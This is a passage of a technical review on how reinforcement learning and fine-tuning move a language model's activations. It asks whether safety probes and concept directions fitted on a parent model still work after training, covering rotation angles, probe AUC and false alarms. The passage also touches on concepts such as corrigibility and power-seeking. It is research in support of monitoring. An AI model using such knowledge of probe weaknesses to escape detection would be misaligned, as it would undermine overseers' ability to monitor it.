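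The vectors often work less well on a related model. Vectors trained on Qwen2.5-7B improved its instruction-tuned version 55% as much as that version's own vectors did. Vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made that same instruction-tuned version worse.

### Scale, shift and gate in robot models

In some robot-control models, reinforcement learning does make large changes around normalisation. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning*, studied models that take in camera images and an instruction and produce movements. The models start from random noise and refine it into a sequence of actions in a few steps. At each step, a component called the Timestep Module turns the step number into a scale *s*, a shift *b* and a gate *g* for each block *F*:

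$$z = (1+s)\odot\mathrm{RMS}(h) + b, \qquad h' = h + g\odot F(z)$$

RMS(*h*) is the activation after normalisation. All three vectors depend only on the step number, so they are the same whatever the robot sees or has to do.

Training a model called π<sub>0.5</sub> on one set of tasks changed 70% to 95% of the weights in its Timestep Modules but fewer than 5% of those in attention and the MLPs, by the same tolerance that Mukherjee and colleagues used. Oh and colleagues then restored parts of the trained models to their original weights. On ManiSkill, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, reinforcement learning raised π<sub>0.5</sub>'s success rate from 42.2% to 89.1%. The rate was 87.5% with only the trained Timestep Modules and 49.4% with only the trained attention and MLP weights.

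The count pointed to the right component here, but it didn't distinguish reinforcement learning from imitation of recorded demonstrations, which also changed most weights in the Timestep Modules. The two differed in the effective rank of their updates, which Oh and colleagues defined as the number of singular components needed to account for 95% of an update's squared size. It was 6 to 30 for reinforcement learning and 250 to 650 for imitation. Reinforcement learning uses only a few fixed timesteps, while imitation normally uses any timestep between 0 and 1. When Oh and colleagues restricted imitation to the same few timesteps, its updates became low-rank too. So the low rank came from the module's training inputs and doesn't seem to be a general property of reinforcement learning.

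In the formula for *z*, the shift *b* cancels out of the difference between the averages of two groups of examples at the same step, so changing *b* does not immediately turn a concept direction computed from that difference. Changing *s* can, because it stretches some coordinates more than others. Oh and colleagues found that reinforcement learning mostly rescaled the existing scale and gate vectors, while the shift vectors gained new directions. Most of the new content was therefore in the shifts, which cancel at least until the next block acts on them.

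The changes in the shift vectors also served as probe directions. On ManiSkill tasks left out of probe training, projections onto these directions predicted success with an AUC of 0.996 for the original π<sub>0.5</sub> and 0.983 for the model after reinforcement learning. On LIBERO-Goal, another set of tasks, the AUC was 0.989 before reinforcement learning and 0.680 after. The trained model failed only about 9% of the time on LIBERO-Goal, so the 0.680 may rest on few failures.

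The results don't transfer directly to language models, where the gains are single stored numbers. They also don't hold equally for all robot models. In GR00T N1.5, full reinforcement learning raised success from 54.4% to 90.3%, but success reached only 61.3% with the trained Timestep Modules alone and 57.9% with the other trained weights alone. Most of the improvement therefore depended on changing both parts together.

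### Protecting the strongest singular directions

*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested whether constraining the weights also keeps activations close to the parent's. Its method adds a penalty to ordinary supervised fine-tuning:

$$\lambda\,\bigl\lVert U_k^{\top}(W - W^0)V_k \bigr\rVert_F^2$$

*W*⁰ is the parent's matrix, the columns of *U*<sub>k</sub> and *V*<sub>k</sub> are its *k* strongest output and input singular directions, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty discourages changes in how the matrix maps those input directions to those output directions, but not other changes to the matrix. The main experiments used *k* = 768.

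The study trained three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics. The penalty reduced the rotation of the leading singular directions in most layers, and it usually kept the average activation on each test closer to the parent model's than ordinary fine-tuning did. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, average accuracy on the mathematics tests was 39.2% with the penalty and 37.8% without it. On other subjects, accuracy fell from 54.1% before training to 53.4% with the penalty and 52.7% without it.

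This is evidence that weight rotation and activation drift are related, but it doesn't establish that rotation is the better predictor, because the penalty may also have made the whole update smaller. The natural control is a penalty on the entire update. The study trained models that way but left them out of the comparison of activation drift.

The drift measure is also a poor guide to concept directions. It measures how far the average activation across all the prompts in a test moves, so it captures shared movement but misses differences between prompts. It did not reliably track what the models could still do, either. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a rival method called Dynamic Fine-Tuning often moved the averages furthest but kept the most accuracy outside mathematics.

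### A better predictor than a count

The size of an update is more informative than its sparsity, but Shiromani's comparison with random updates showed that updates of equal size can have vastly different effects on a model's outputs. Rotation of the leading singular directions adds information about where the change is, but it still ignores which inputs the matrix actually receives. A more direct measure is the average squared change in the matrix's output on real prompts:

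$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \Delta W\, n \rVert^2 = \mathrm{tr}\bigl(\Delta W\, C\, \Delta W^{\top}\bigr), \qquad C = \mathbb{E}[n n^{\top}]$$

The matrix *C* records how large the inputs are in each direction, and the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

Suppose one input coordinate is always 100, and another is 1 for unsafe prompts and −1 for safe ones. Changing a single weight that multiplies the first coordinate by 0.01 moves the output by 1, while the same change to a weight that multiplies the second moves it by only 0.01. The two updates have the same sparsity, size and rank, but the first moves the output 100 times as much, as the formula predicts.

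The order is reversed for a concept direction, where the second update has the larger effect. The first update moves every prompt equally, so it cancels out when one class average is subtracted from the other, while the second changes the difference between the classes by 0.02. Predicting how far the direction turns therefore requires applying Δ*W* to the difference between the class averages, as in the earlier single-matrix formula.

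Both calculations cover only one matrix. Extending them to a whole model requires the derivatives *J* for every later layer, so it is simpler to run the same labelled prompts through the parent and the trained model and measure the movement directly.

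## How far activations and learned features move overall

Several groups have run the same text through a parent model and its trained version and compared the activations without choosing a concept first. After reinforcement learning, measures that summarise the whole activation space usually show little change, but measures of individual features or tokens show more.

### Comparing how inputs relate to each other

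Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures whether two models arrange the same inputs in the same way. For each model, researchers subtract the average activation and then take the dot product of every pair of inputs. This gives a table *K* for the parent and a table *L* for the trained model, and CKA is the cosine between the two tables:

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij} L_{ij}^2}}$$

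*PRISM* (Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) used centered kernel alignment (CKA) to compare models' activations before and after reinforcement learning. The models had first gone through mid-training, an extra round of training on high-quality text after pretraining. Across three models and three types of text, with 200 prompts of each type, CKA stayed above 0.998. Reinforcement learning changed about 5% of the weights, while mid-training changed more than 90%.

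They also found that reinforcement learning left the same footprint in the weights whether or not the model had been mid-trained first, but it worked well only on the mid-trained models. Weight updates that look alike can therefore have very different effects.

Shenfeld and colleagues used a more local version of CKA, which keeps only pairs of inputs that are among each other's nearest neighbours in both models. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on new tasks and compared the trained models with the original model on random Wikipedia paragraphs unrelated to the training. For models with similar accuracy on the new task, the score was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning.

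The fall to 0.56 shows that the score can detect a large change, so the 0.94 is informative. The reinforcement learning had no penalty for moving away from the parent model, so such a penalty isn't needed to keep the neighbourhoods similar. The learning rates tried for the two methods also overlapped, so smaller steps are a less likely explanation here than in most comparisons.

However, both scores depend only on how inputs relate to each other, which a rotation doesn't change. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the quarter turn left all dot products between centred activations unchanged. CKA and the neighbourhood score would therefore both be exactly 1, even though the old probe failed.

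CKA can also miss a change in a concept that accounts for little of the variation between inputs. Suppose the inputs vary mostly along one direction, and a concept at right angles to it has *r* times as much variance. If training replaces the concept with something unrelated of the same size, then

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{1}{1+r^2}$$

For *r* = 4%, this is 0.998, so training could remove the concept completely without lowering CKA below the range that Runwal and colleagues measured. Nabi calls CKA a population-level statistic for this kind of reason, and treats it as a complement to the cosine between matching activations, which, unlike CKA, changes when the whole space rotates.

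The total distance that activations move doesn't reliably predict how much a model forgets. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small image classifier hundreds of times to test this. The size of the activation change explained 52% to 55% of the variation in forgetting, while the KL divergence between the old and new outputs on the training task explained 96%. Different training methods caused different amounts of forgetting even when the activations moved equally far.

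### The lazy regime

Theorists say that a network trains in the "lazy" regime if it stays so close to its starting point that a straight-line approximation describes the result:

$$f_{\theta}(x) \approx f_{\theta^0}(x) + \nabla_\theta f_{\theta^0}(x)\cdot(\theta - \theta^0)$$

Here θ⁰ and θ are the weights before and after training, and the gradient ∇ measures how sensitive the parent's output is to each weight. A network in this regime fits new data by reusing its existing features. If it starts to learn new features, the gradients change and the approximation fails.

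*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* tested this on released models. For each model, it computed the straight-line prediction from the parent's gradients and measured the KL divergence between that prediction and the trained model.

| Parent | Trained model | Method | KL from the straight-line prediction | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | GT-Qwen3-8B-Base | GRPO | 0.042 | 79.9% |
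| Qwen3-4B | Polaris-4B-Preview | DAPO | 0.052 | 79.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepScaleR-1.5B | GRPO | 0.06 | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepCoder-1.5B | GRPO | 0.125 | 45.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | SFT | 12.73 | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | SFT | 17.95 | 69.5% |

(DAPO is a variant of GRPO that drops the KL penalty and allows larger increases in a token's probability.)

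The approximation works well for every model trained with reinforcement learning and fails for the other two. The sparsity figure for Klear-Reasoner, in the last row, conflicts with *The Path Not Taken*, which counted only 0.6% unchanged weights for the same pair of models. The two papers agree exactly on DeepScaleR, so a different counting rule is unlikely to explain the conflict, and one of the Klear-Reasoner figures is probably wrong. If the one in the last row is correct, the model is a striking example of a sparse update with a large, nonlinear effect.

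Much of the contrast may come from the size of the updates. The error of a straight-line approximation grows roughly with the square of the update's size, so an update ten times as large should give an error about a hundred times as large. Yu and colleagues found a gap of about that size between DeepScaleR's update and one from supervised fine-tuning of the same parent.

Lazy training makes it easier to predict how activations will move, because it supports first-order formulas like the one for adding up changes across layers, but concept directions can still move. For example, the output of a single matrix is exactly linear in its weights, so a first-order prediction is exact for any update to that matrix, including the earlier update that turned a concept direction by 17.5 degrees by changing one entry.

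The same study also compared activations directly. The researchers centred the activations at each layer and found the *k* directions along which they varied most, in the parent and in the trained model. They then averaged the angles between the two sets of directions:

$$\mathrm{MPA} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\arccos\,\sigma_i\!\left(V_{\text{parent}}V_{\text{trained}}^{\top}\right)$$

The rows of each *V* are the *k* directions, and σ<sub>i</sub> is the *i*-th singular value of the product. The resulting angles, called principal angles, are all zero if both sets of directions span the same subspace. They were consistently small after reinforcement learning and much larger after supervised fine-tuning. The same was true of the changes in how much the activations varied along the main directions.

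Principal angles would reveal a rotation that CKA misses only if the rotation moves the main directions into a different subspace. In the two-dimensional example with *k* = 2, the subspace is the whole plane before and after the quarter turn, so both principal angles are zero. A concept direction outside the top *k* could also turn by any amount without affecting the average.

### Hard problems and long training

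Reinforcement learning doesn't always stay in the lazy regime. In the study, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was trained on math problems grouped by difficulty. When it was trained only on hard problems and the run was extended from 512 to 2,048 steps, the straight-line approximation began to break down.

At the same time, the model became steadily better at problems that the parent had never solved, measured by whether at least one of 128 attempts was correct. But it gradually forgot how to solve easier ones, and its average accuracy on a standard set of 500 problems fell. The researchers attribute the forgetting to movement away from the parent's representations. This is plausible, but they tracked only the approximation to the outputs in the long run, so the size of any rotation in the activations is unknown.

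A smaller experiment connects this with sparsity. The researchers pretrained a digit classifier on data in which some digits were much rarer than others, then trained it with GRPO. The more uneven the pretraining data, the sparser the GRPO updates were and the longer the classifier took to learn the rare digits.

Evidence from short runs on familiar problems may therefore not apply to a long run meant to teach a model something new. The general argument for stability is weaker for such long runs, and developers may particularly want a working monitor for them.

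### Following one dictionary through training

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, looked at individual features. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics with GRPO for 600 steps and saved it every 50 steps, which gave 13 checkpoints including the parent. At each checkpoint, they recorded the residual stream at the last token of the prompt. They then trained a single sparse autoencoder on activations from all the checkpoints and froze it, so that each feature had the same direction throughout. The autoencoder had 12,288 features and allowed 32 to be active at a time.

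They measured the overlap between the sets of features active in the parent and in a later checkpoint:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The overlap between *A* and *B* fell smoothly from 1 to 0.716. When each set contains 32 features, as it does for a single prompt, this means that about 27 features are the same and five have been replaced.

The SAE's reconstruction error hardly changed, with the share of unexplained variance rising from 0.521 to 0.539. This shows that the changing features weren't a sign of the dictionary breaking down. It is weaker evidence that an old dictionary will keep working, because Du and colleagues included the later checkpoints in the SAE's training data. A dictionary trained only on the parent might do worse. The SAE also left more than half of the variance unexplained from the start, and a concept direction could move within that unexplained part without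 affecting any feature.

The overlap of 0.716 is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' finding that nearly all of the most common features stay common. If two common features swap the tokens they fire on, both stay common, but the overlap for each of those tokens falls.

Du and colleagues also measured each feature's drift, the change in its average activation between the parent and the last checkpoint. They fitted a separate SAE at each of five depths and took the largest drift of any feature:

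| Layer (of 28) | 6 | 13 | 20 | 24 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest feature drift | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.017 | 0.032 | 0.060 |

Elsewhere, the paper reports drifts of up to 0.81 for individual features at layer 27. Those values don't fit this scale, so the trend is more useful than the absolute numbers. The trend suggests that a probe in the middle of the network is safer than one near the output.

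The features that became more active mostly concerned layout, such as paragraph breaks, the start of a new reasoning step and the symbols around mathematical expressions. Features for the people, objects and units in a problem became less active. About 86% of the total increase happened in the first 50 steps.

To test whether the layout features mattered, Du and colleagues added the features' directions to the parent's activations. This raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format from 5.0% to 19.2%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 17.5%. Accuracy regardless of format rose only from 27.5% to 33.3%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 30.8%. The short reinforcement learning run seems mainly to have taught this model to format its answers correctly, and directions that already worked in the parent were enough to produce most of that effect.

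This fits the idea that reinforcement learning changes how active existing features are without changing their directions. But a fixed dictionary can't fully test this, because if a concept direction turned from one feature towards another, the first feature's SAE activation would fall and the second's would rise, just as they would if two separate concepts had changed in strength.

The results also depend on the SAE used. When Du and colleagues trained several kinds of SAE on the same activations, the directions that increased most had a cosine similarity of only about 0.30 between different sparse types, compared with about 0.05 for random directions. All of the SAEs showed the general pattern of more layout and less content, but the drift of a single feature may partly reflect the SAE that defined it.

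### How cosines can stay high while features change

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, found a much larger gap between raw activations and SAE features. The study used supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning, but it helps explain what the two kinds of measurement respond to. Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small instruction-tuned model, separately on four tasks, then used frozen SAEs trained on the parent model to encode activations from before and after fine-tuning. The table gives the average cosine similarity between matching tokens before and after fine-tuning.

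| Task | Raw, layer 7 | SAE features, layer 7 | Raw, layer 22 | SAE features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Responding to harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

A raw cosine of 0.960 sounds close to 1, but it allows a good deal of movement. For two vectors of equal length,

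$$\frac{\lVert h' - h \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert} = \sqrt{2(1-\cos)}$$

which gives 28% for a cosine of 0.960, far more than Tsatsos measured in his reinforcement learning checkpoints.

As in the two-dimensional example, the raw cosine also stays high when all the activations share a large component. Suppose every activation is the sum of a shared vector of length 10 and a perpendicular component of length 2 that depends on the input. If training replaces the second component with an unrelated vector of the same length, the raw cosine is still 100/104, or about 0.96, although nothing specific to the input remains. An SAE subtracts a fixed offset before it encodes an activation. If the offset removes most of the shared vector, the features depend mainly on the component that changed.

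The encoder's thresholds widen the gap further. In these SAEs, a feature is zero unless its input exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 1 and the input falls from 1.01 to 0.99, the feature drops from 1.01 to zero. If ten features are equally active before training, and after training four of them are off and four others are on at the same strength, the cosine between the feature values before and after is 0.6, even if each switch needed only a small change in the activation.

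The raw cosine therefore understates changes in what is specific to each input, while the feature cosine can overstate them. A large dictionary may also contain several features with nearly the same direction. If one of these activates in place of another, the feature cosine falls, but the output of a linear probe on the raw activation would barely change. A low feature cosine is a good reason to distrust an old SAE's labels, but much weaker evidence that a particular concept direction has changed.

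Chopra also found that a single direction accounted for 68% to 89% of the variance in layer 7's activation changes, depending on the task. In layer 22, the largest share for any one direction was only 17% to 33%. The risk to a concept in early layers therefore depends mostly on how it relates to one direction of movement, while in late layers it depends on many directions.

Some of the affected features were unrelated to the training task. Chopra moved the parent's activations along the main directions of change and listed the features that most often switched on or off. For the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, four of the ten features listed at layer 22 concerned programming. Ten features are a small sample, and a language model assigned the categories. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that training leaves a concept unaffected because it has little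 to do with the task.

### Change concentrated on a few tokens

Most of these measurements average over tokens or use only the end of the prompt, so they could miss an important change at a few points in the model's answers. In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) took answers to competition mathematics problems from versions of Qwen2.5-32B trained with reinforcement learning, gave the same text to the parent model, and compared the two models' next-token probabilities at every token. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and never exceeds about 0.69.

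The divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of tokens in a model trained with DAPO, and at more than 98% in SimpleRL, a model trained with GRPO under tighter constraints. On average, the divergence was largest near the beginning of an answer and rose slightly again at the end, although individual answers had large divergences throughout. Supervised fine-tuning changed the predictions at many more tokens.

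The few tokens that changed accounted for most of the gain. Meng and colleagues let the parent write the answers but took the next token from the trained model wherever the two disagreed strongly. With SimpleRL, replacing about 38 tokens per answer, or 3.9%, raised accuracy from 8.2% to over 25%, about the trained model's level. Conversely, putting about 29 of the parent's tokens into each of SimpleRL's answers lowered accuracy from 25.5% to under 8.3%. The DAPO model had improved much more, and raising the parent's accuracy from 8.2% to over 44% took about 280 replacements per answer.

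Reinforcement learning mostly reordered tokens that the parent model already ranked as likely. Even at the tokens with large differences, the trained model's top-ranked token was among the parent's top three more than 80% of the time with DAPO and more than 90% with SimpleRL.

If activations also change mainly at a few tokens, averages will hide it. Suppose the cosine between matching activations is 1 at 98% of tokens and 0.5 at the other 2%. The average is 0.99, which suggests almost no change, but a probe could fail at the tokens that determine how the output continues. In one of the DAPO runs, the largest divergences grew faster than the typical ones, so an average would become less representative as training went on.

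Similar predictions don't guarantee similar activations. The parent had already predicted most of the unchanged tokens with confidence, and confident predictions change little when the scores shift. Suppose training lowers the score of the leading token by 0.5 relative to all the others. A probability of 50% falls to about 38%, while a probability of 99.9% falls only to about 99.8%. The activations could have moved equally far in both cases. Because few predictions changed, the activations may therefore look more stable than they are.

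Du and colleagues found one difference in activations that appeared while the model was writing. A small set of features, which their model needed for arithmetic, stayed active through the answer after reinforcement learning but faded in the parent model. Measurements on Wikipedia paragraphs or on the last token of a prompt would not have revealed this difference.

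## What happens to particular concept directions and probes

A few researchers have fitted a concept direction on a model before and after reinforcement learning. Their results range from almost no rotation to an average rotation of more than 60 degrees.

### The safety direction after reinforcement learning

Tsatsos trained a logistic-regression probe on a base model to separate XSTest's safe and unsafe prompts, then applied it unchanged to a version of the same model trained by reinforcement learning alone. He tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B, with trained versions from the public SimpleRL-Zoo collection. The probe's AUC changed by at most 0.002. The cosine between the safety directions before and after training (from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one) was at least 0.999, so the direction turned by less than 3 degrees. Corresponding activations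 in the two versions had an average cosine of at least 0.9998.

Tsatsos calls this a preliminary run and kept less complete records of it than of his main study. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, he didn't record which of three SimpleRL releases he used. He warns that one can't draw conclusions about reinforcement learning in general from checkpoints this close to their parent models.

The activations barely changed, but the behaviour of at least one of these models probably did. In Meng and colleagues' tests, SimpleRL training tripled Qwen2.5-32B's score on competition problems. Tsatsos lists only one SimpleRL release based on that model, so he presumably tested the same one. If so, the training barely moved the safety direction despite a large gain in mathematics, which is useful for someone who wants to keep a safety probe.

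However, rounding may have removed many of the small differences between parent and trained model in the 32-billion-parameter pair before Tsatsos measured them. In the main study, he loaded models of this size with only four bits per weight to fit them in memory, and he may have done the same in the preliminary run. He also averaged the activations over the last eight tokens of each prompt, so the test didn't cover what happens while the model writes an answer.

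### Larger turns after distillation and instruction tuning

The main study used models that had changed more. DeepSeek made the distilled versions by fine-tuning the same four parents on about 800,000 examples curated with its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. The instruction-tuned versions are the original developers' chat models, and Llama's instruction tuning included reinforcement learning from human feedback.

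XSTest contains ten types of safe prompt and eight types of unsafe prompt. Tsatsos grouped each safe type with the unsafe type that shares its alarming words, held out one group at a time, and trained the probe on the rest. A probe that had only memorised the words in its training prompts would therefore have done badly on the held-out group.

| Parent | Trained version | Turn of safety direction | Old probe on parent | Old probe on trained model | New probe on trained model |
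|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Distilled | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Instruction-tuned | 33.6° | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction-tuned | 24.2° | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
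| Qwen2.5-14B | Instruction-tuned | 17.4° | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Instruction-tuned | 17.1° | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

The last three columns are AUCs. The old probe's AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.027, and the change had no clear relation to how far the direction turned.

Comparing the old probe's results on the trained models with its results on the parent understates how much performance is lost by keeping it. The classes were slightly easier to separate in the trained models, which made up for the old probe's poorer fit. A new probe beat the old one by 0.006 to 0.033 in every case.

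Tsatsos repeated the test on OR-Bench, an independent collection with 1,319 harmless prompts that sound dangerous and 655 toxic ones. The old probes' AUCs changed by −0.015 to +0.053, though they started lower than in the original test, at 0.669 to 0.840.

He also checked whether the safety direction was unusual. For each pair of parent and distilled model, he built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How" or is longer than the median. Most of them turned about as far as the safety direction, and the one for prompt length turned further in every family. Distillation therefore changed many directions in these models, not only the one for safety.

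The probes' alarm thresholds, which AUC does not take into account, transferred less well to the distilled models. At their default setting, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts on the parent models and 38% to 68% on the distilled models. AUC on OR-Bench changed by no more than 0.042, so checking AUC alone would have missed the increase in false alarms.

### From an angle to an AUC

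Why would a turn of 35 degrees cost so little? Suppose the probe's scores for safe prompts and for unsafe prompts follow two bell curves with the same spread, and the centres of the curves are *D* spreads apart. The difference between the scores of a random unsafe prompt and a random safe one averages *D* spreads and has a spread √2 times as large as either curve's. AUC is the chance that this difference is positive:

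$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{D}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad D = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{AUC})$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Tsatsos uses the second formula to turn a measured AUC into a separation.

Now suppose that in activation space the two classes form equally round clouds, and the only problem with the old probe is that the concept direction has turned away from it by an angle θ. The centres of the clouds then look closer together along the old probe's direction, but the spread is the same, so

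$$D_{\text{old probe}} = D_{\text{new probe}} \cos\theta$$

The table applies this to one concept that a new probe reads fairly well (AUC 0.90) and another that it reads almost perfectly.

| Turn | cos θ | Old probe's AUC if a new probe gets 0.90 | Old probe's AUC if a new probe gets 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17° | 0.956 | 0.890 | 0.9998 |
| 35° | 0.819 | 0.853 | 0.999 |
| 63° | 0.453 | 0.719 | 0.954 |
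| 80° | 0.173 | 0.588 | 0.740 |

The cosine of an angle falls slowly as the angle grows from zero, and AUC changes little when the classes are already far apart. Even by this formula, a 35-degree rotation lowers the old probe's AUC by less than 0.05 when a new probe would get an AUC of 0.90.

The probes in Tsatsos's distilled models kept 88% to 98% of the separation available to a new probe, more than the 82% to 86% that the formula predicts from the angles. In the instruction-tuned models, some probes kept more than predicted and others kept less. Tsatsos treats the pattern as exploratory because it is based on four model families and the intervals for individual families are wide.

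One likely reason is that real clouds aren't round. Suppose the parent's classes are 2 units apart along a first axis, with a spread of 1, and training adds a difference of 1.15 units along a second axis. The concept direction turns by 30 degrees, but the old probe reads only the first axis, so it works as well as before. A new probe can use both axes. If the spread along the second axis is also 1, the new probe's separation is 2.3 and the old probe's is 87% of that, as the cosine predicts. If the spread along the second axis is 5, the added difference is too noisy to help much, so the new probe's separation is only 2.01 and the old probe's is 99% of that.

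The example also shows that an angle is only half of what we need to know. For a probe that uses the difference between the class averages as its direction, training multiplies the distance between the averages, as the old probe measures it, by

$$r\cos\theta$$

where *r* is the new distance between the averages divided by the old one. Here *r* is 1.15 and cos θ is 0.87, so the product is 1 and the old probe loses nothing. If training had instead turned the difference by 30 degrees without lengthening it, the old probe would have lost 13% of its separation.

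### A large turn after GRPO

Nabi found a much larger turn than Tsatsos did. Nabi ran Qwen3-0.6B and a public GRPO-trained version of it on 200 mathematics problems and 200 trivia questions, matched for length, and recorded the activation at the last token of each formatted prompt in all 28 layers. Nabi then compared the directions that separate the problems from the trivia in the two models.

The cosine between old and new directions averaged 0.453 across layers, or an angle of 63 degrees. It was high in the earliest layers, fell to 0.173 (80 degrees) around layer 15, and then partly recovered. Directions from logistic-regression probes gave almost the same average, 0.445. New probes still had a perfect AUC, and their best accuracy fell only from 99.75% to 99.5%.

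Nabi didn't test the old probe on the trained model. For classes this far apart, the last column of the table above gives a rough estimate of the AUC it might have had, around 0.95 at a typical layer and 0.74 at the worst one. The true figures could be better or worse, because the formula assumes that each class's activations form a round cloud and that training didn't change the distance between the classes. But a cosine of 0.453 doesn't by itself mean that the old probe failed.

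The perfect score of the new probes also doesn't show that the model still distinguishes reasoning from recall internally, because a new probe could sort these prompts by their words alone. A classifier that saw only how often each word occurred in a prompt reached an AUC of 0.991, since mathematics problems and trivia questions use different vocabulary. Nabi acknowledges this and claims only that the two groups of prompts remain separable.

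There were also no control directions, and Nabi notes that the cosine can't distinguish a rotation specific to this concept from a change that affects every direction equally. A general change is quite possible, because the activations as a whole had drifted a lot, with an average of 0.24 across layers and 0.51 at the last one.

The choice of coordinates may also matter, since Nabi compared raw activations without the rescaling that Tsatsos used. In Tsatsos's study, raw cosines were higher on average than rescaled ones but much less stable, so it's hard to guess whether rescaling would raise or lower Nabi's figure.

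### Was it the right parent?

Nabi may not have compared the GRPO model with the checkpoint it was trained from. The comparison used a "custom Qwen3-0.6B base implementation", and Nabi doesn't name the weights loaded into it.

Qwen released two models of this size. Qwen3-0.6B-Base has had only pretraining, according to FriendliAI's *Qwen3 Highlights*. Qwen3-0.6B was trained further as an assistant that can reason before it answers. The GRPO run started from the assistant, according to the *Model Card for Qwen3-0.6B-GRPO-GSM8K-Think-Liger* and Featherless' *Qwen3 0.6B GRPO GSM8K Think* (2025). If Nabi used the pretrained weights, the 63 degrees include the effect of all the training that turned the base model into an assistant, and GRPO may account for little of the change.

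Nabi may well have used the right weights. The card for another model from Nabi's project, Open Post-Training System's *Qwen3-0.6B RLVR-GRPO*, lists Qwen/Qwen3-0.6B as its "Base Model", so "base" in the study could also refer to the assistant. But model cards commonly use that label for whatever model a training run started from, so the card doesn't settle the question.

The size of the change is a further reason for doubt, because a short run of reinforcement learning would have had to move the activations further than fine-tuning on 800,000 examples moved those of the distilled models. The GRPO run seems to have been modest. Its final checkpoint is number 180, presumably a count of training steps, and accuracy on school mathematics rose from 56.3% to 60.7% in its developer's own tests. Yet the average cosine between matching activations in Nabi's comparison was about 0.76, lower than the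 0.79 to 0.96 between the distilled models and their parents in Tsatsos's preliminary run.

That is possible, because the two studies used models of different sizes and read different tokens. The model's answer starts right after the last token of a formatted prompt, and training may have changed how it starts. But the gap would be easier to explain if the GRPO model was trained from a different parent than the one named. If Nabi used two different programs, a difference between the custom implementation and the code that ran the trained model would also explain it more easily. A researcher could test both explanations by running the named parent and the GRPO model with the same code.

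The result also provides little evidence about sparsity, because Nabi didn't count the changed weights and the model card lists the checkpoint's weights as 32-bit numbers, a format in which reinforcement learning updates usually aren't sparse.

### Seven concepts in four models

Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, compared more concepts and did the training themselves, so each model's parent is known. They trained each of four instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on mathematics or programming, using GRPO or supervised fine-tuning. For some models they also tried a form of fine-tuning that penalises changes in the model's output probabilities.

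They then examined seven concepts: refusal, sycophancy, stereotyping, corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), self-awareness, power-seeking, and coordination with other AI systems. For refusal they contrasted harmful and harmless prompts. For the others they used pairs of similar texts, one showing the behaviour and one not. At the layer where the two groups were easiest to separate, they computed

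$$r = \frac{\lVert \mu_{\text{pos}} - \mu_{\text{neg}} \rVert_{\text{trained}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{pos}} - \mu_{\text{neg}} \rVert_{\text{parent}}}$$

where each μ is the average activation of one group. A ratio below 1 means that training moved the groups closer together.

GRPO largely preserved the distances, while supervised fine-tuning shrank several of them, including those for refusal and power-seeking. The effect of penalised fine-tuning was between the two. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct trained on mathematics, the refusal ratio was 0.87 with a weak penalty and 0.92 with stronger ones.

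Behaviour also changed less after GRPO than after supervised fine-tuning. Across 60 combinations of model and alignment test, scores changed by an average of 1.5 percentage points after GRPO and 5.0 points after supervised fine-tuning. For each of the seven concepts, the change in distance was correlated with the change in the matching behaviour, with strengths ranging from 0.57 for coordination to 0.95 for power-seeking. These correlations pool checkpoints from across the study, though, so the large changes from supervised fine-tuning probably account for much of the relationship. The correlations therefore aren't evidence that the ratio would detect a small change after reinforcement learning.

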